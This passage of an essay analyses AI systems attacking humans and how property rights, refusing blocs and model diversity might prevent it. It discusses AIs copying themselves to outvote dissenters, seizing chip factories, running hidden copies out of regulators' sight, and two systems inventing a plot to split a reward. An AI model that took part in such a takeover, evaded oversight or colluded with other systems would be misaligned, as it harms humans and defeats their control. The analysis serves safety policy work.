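Contract and property rights would make the human offer more believable. If the bloc refused to join the attackers and the attack failed, the courts would still exist and could make humans pay what they had promised. The attackers could not offer the same assurance, because their success might destroy the courts.

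However, paying AI systems not to attack could encourage them to make threats. Humans might instead pay them for evidence that other systems are planning an attack, but two systems could invent a plot and share the reward.

### Outnumbering the dissenters

AI systems that wanted war might be able to copy themselves instead of paying others to join them. Salib and Goldstein note that AIs can reproduce as easily as someone can copy and paste a file, and that unsupervised AIs could soon outnumber humans many times over. They warn that contract and property rights might no longer give a system a reason to keep the peace if it could easily coordinate with many copies of itself. They therefore argue that AIs should not have a right to reproduce.

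The balance could change quickly. If one of ten equal blocs doubled in number every week while the others stayed the same, after seven weeks it would make up 93 per cent of all the AI systems and could decide any simple-majority vote on its own.

However, more copies do not automatically mean more power, because every copy needs chips and electricity to run. If the bloc's supply of these stayed the same, it would have 128 times as many copies after seven weeks, but each could run for only 1/128 of the time. To gain power, it would have to buy or seize more computers, which other systems and humans might notice. Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law could require AIs to share copies of their weights with regulators, which might help to identify unauthorised copies. This would help less if a system could run copies on computers that regulators did not know about.

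The attackers also could not get chips by outvoting a bloc that ran the factory. They would have to take over the factory and train copies to run it. If willing copies replaced five of the ten blocs in the original example, the remaining five, deciding independently, would still prevent the attack 83 per cent of the time. Copies would therefore have to replace most of the potential dissenters to remove most of the protection.

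But customers could reduce the variety of AI systems even if no system copied itself. Companies run more copies of whichever model sells best, so one model might end up doing most of the important jobs. If nine of the ten blocs ran on the same model and shared its disposition, the ten would in effect make only two independent decisions. Refusals would then prevent the attack 51 per cent of the time instead of 97 per cent.

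Denying AI systems a right to reproduce would not solve this problem, because people would be making the copies. Governments could limit how many power grids, chip factories and data centres relied on any one model, though some operators would then have to use a less suitable or more expensive model. The limit would help only if the alternatives behaved differently, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the most accurate models also make the most similar mistakes.
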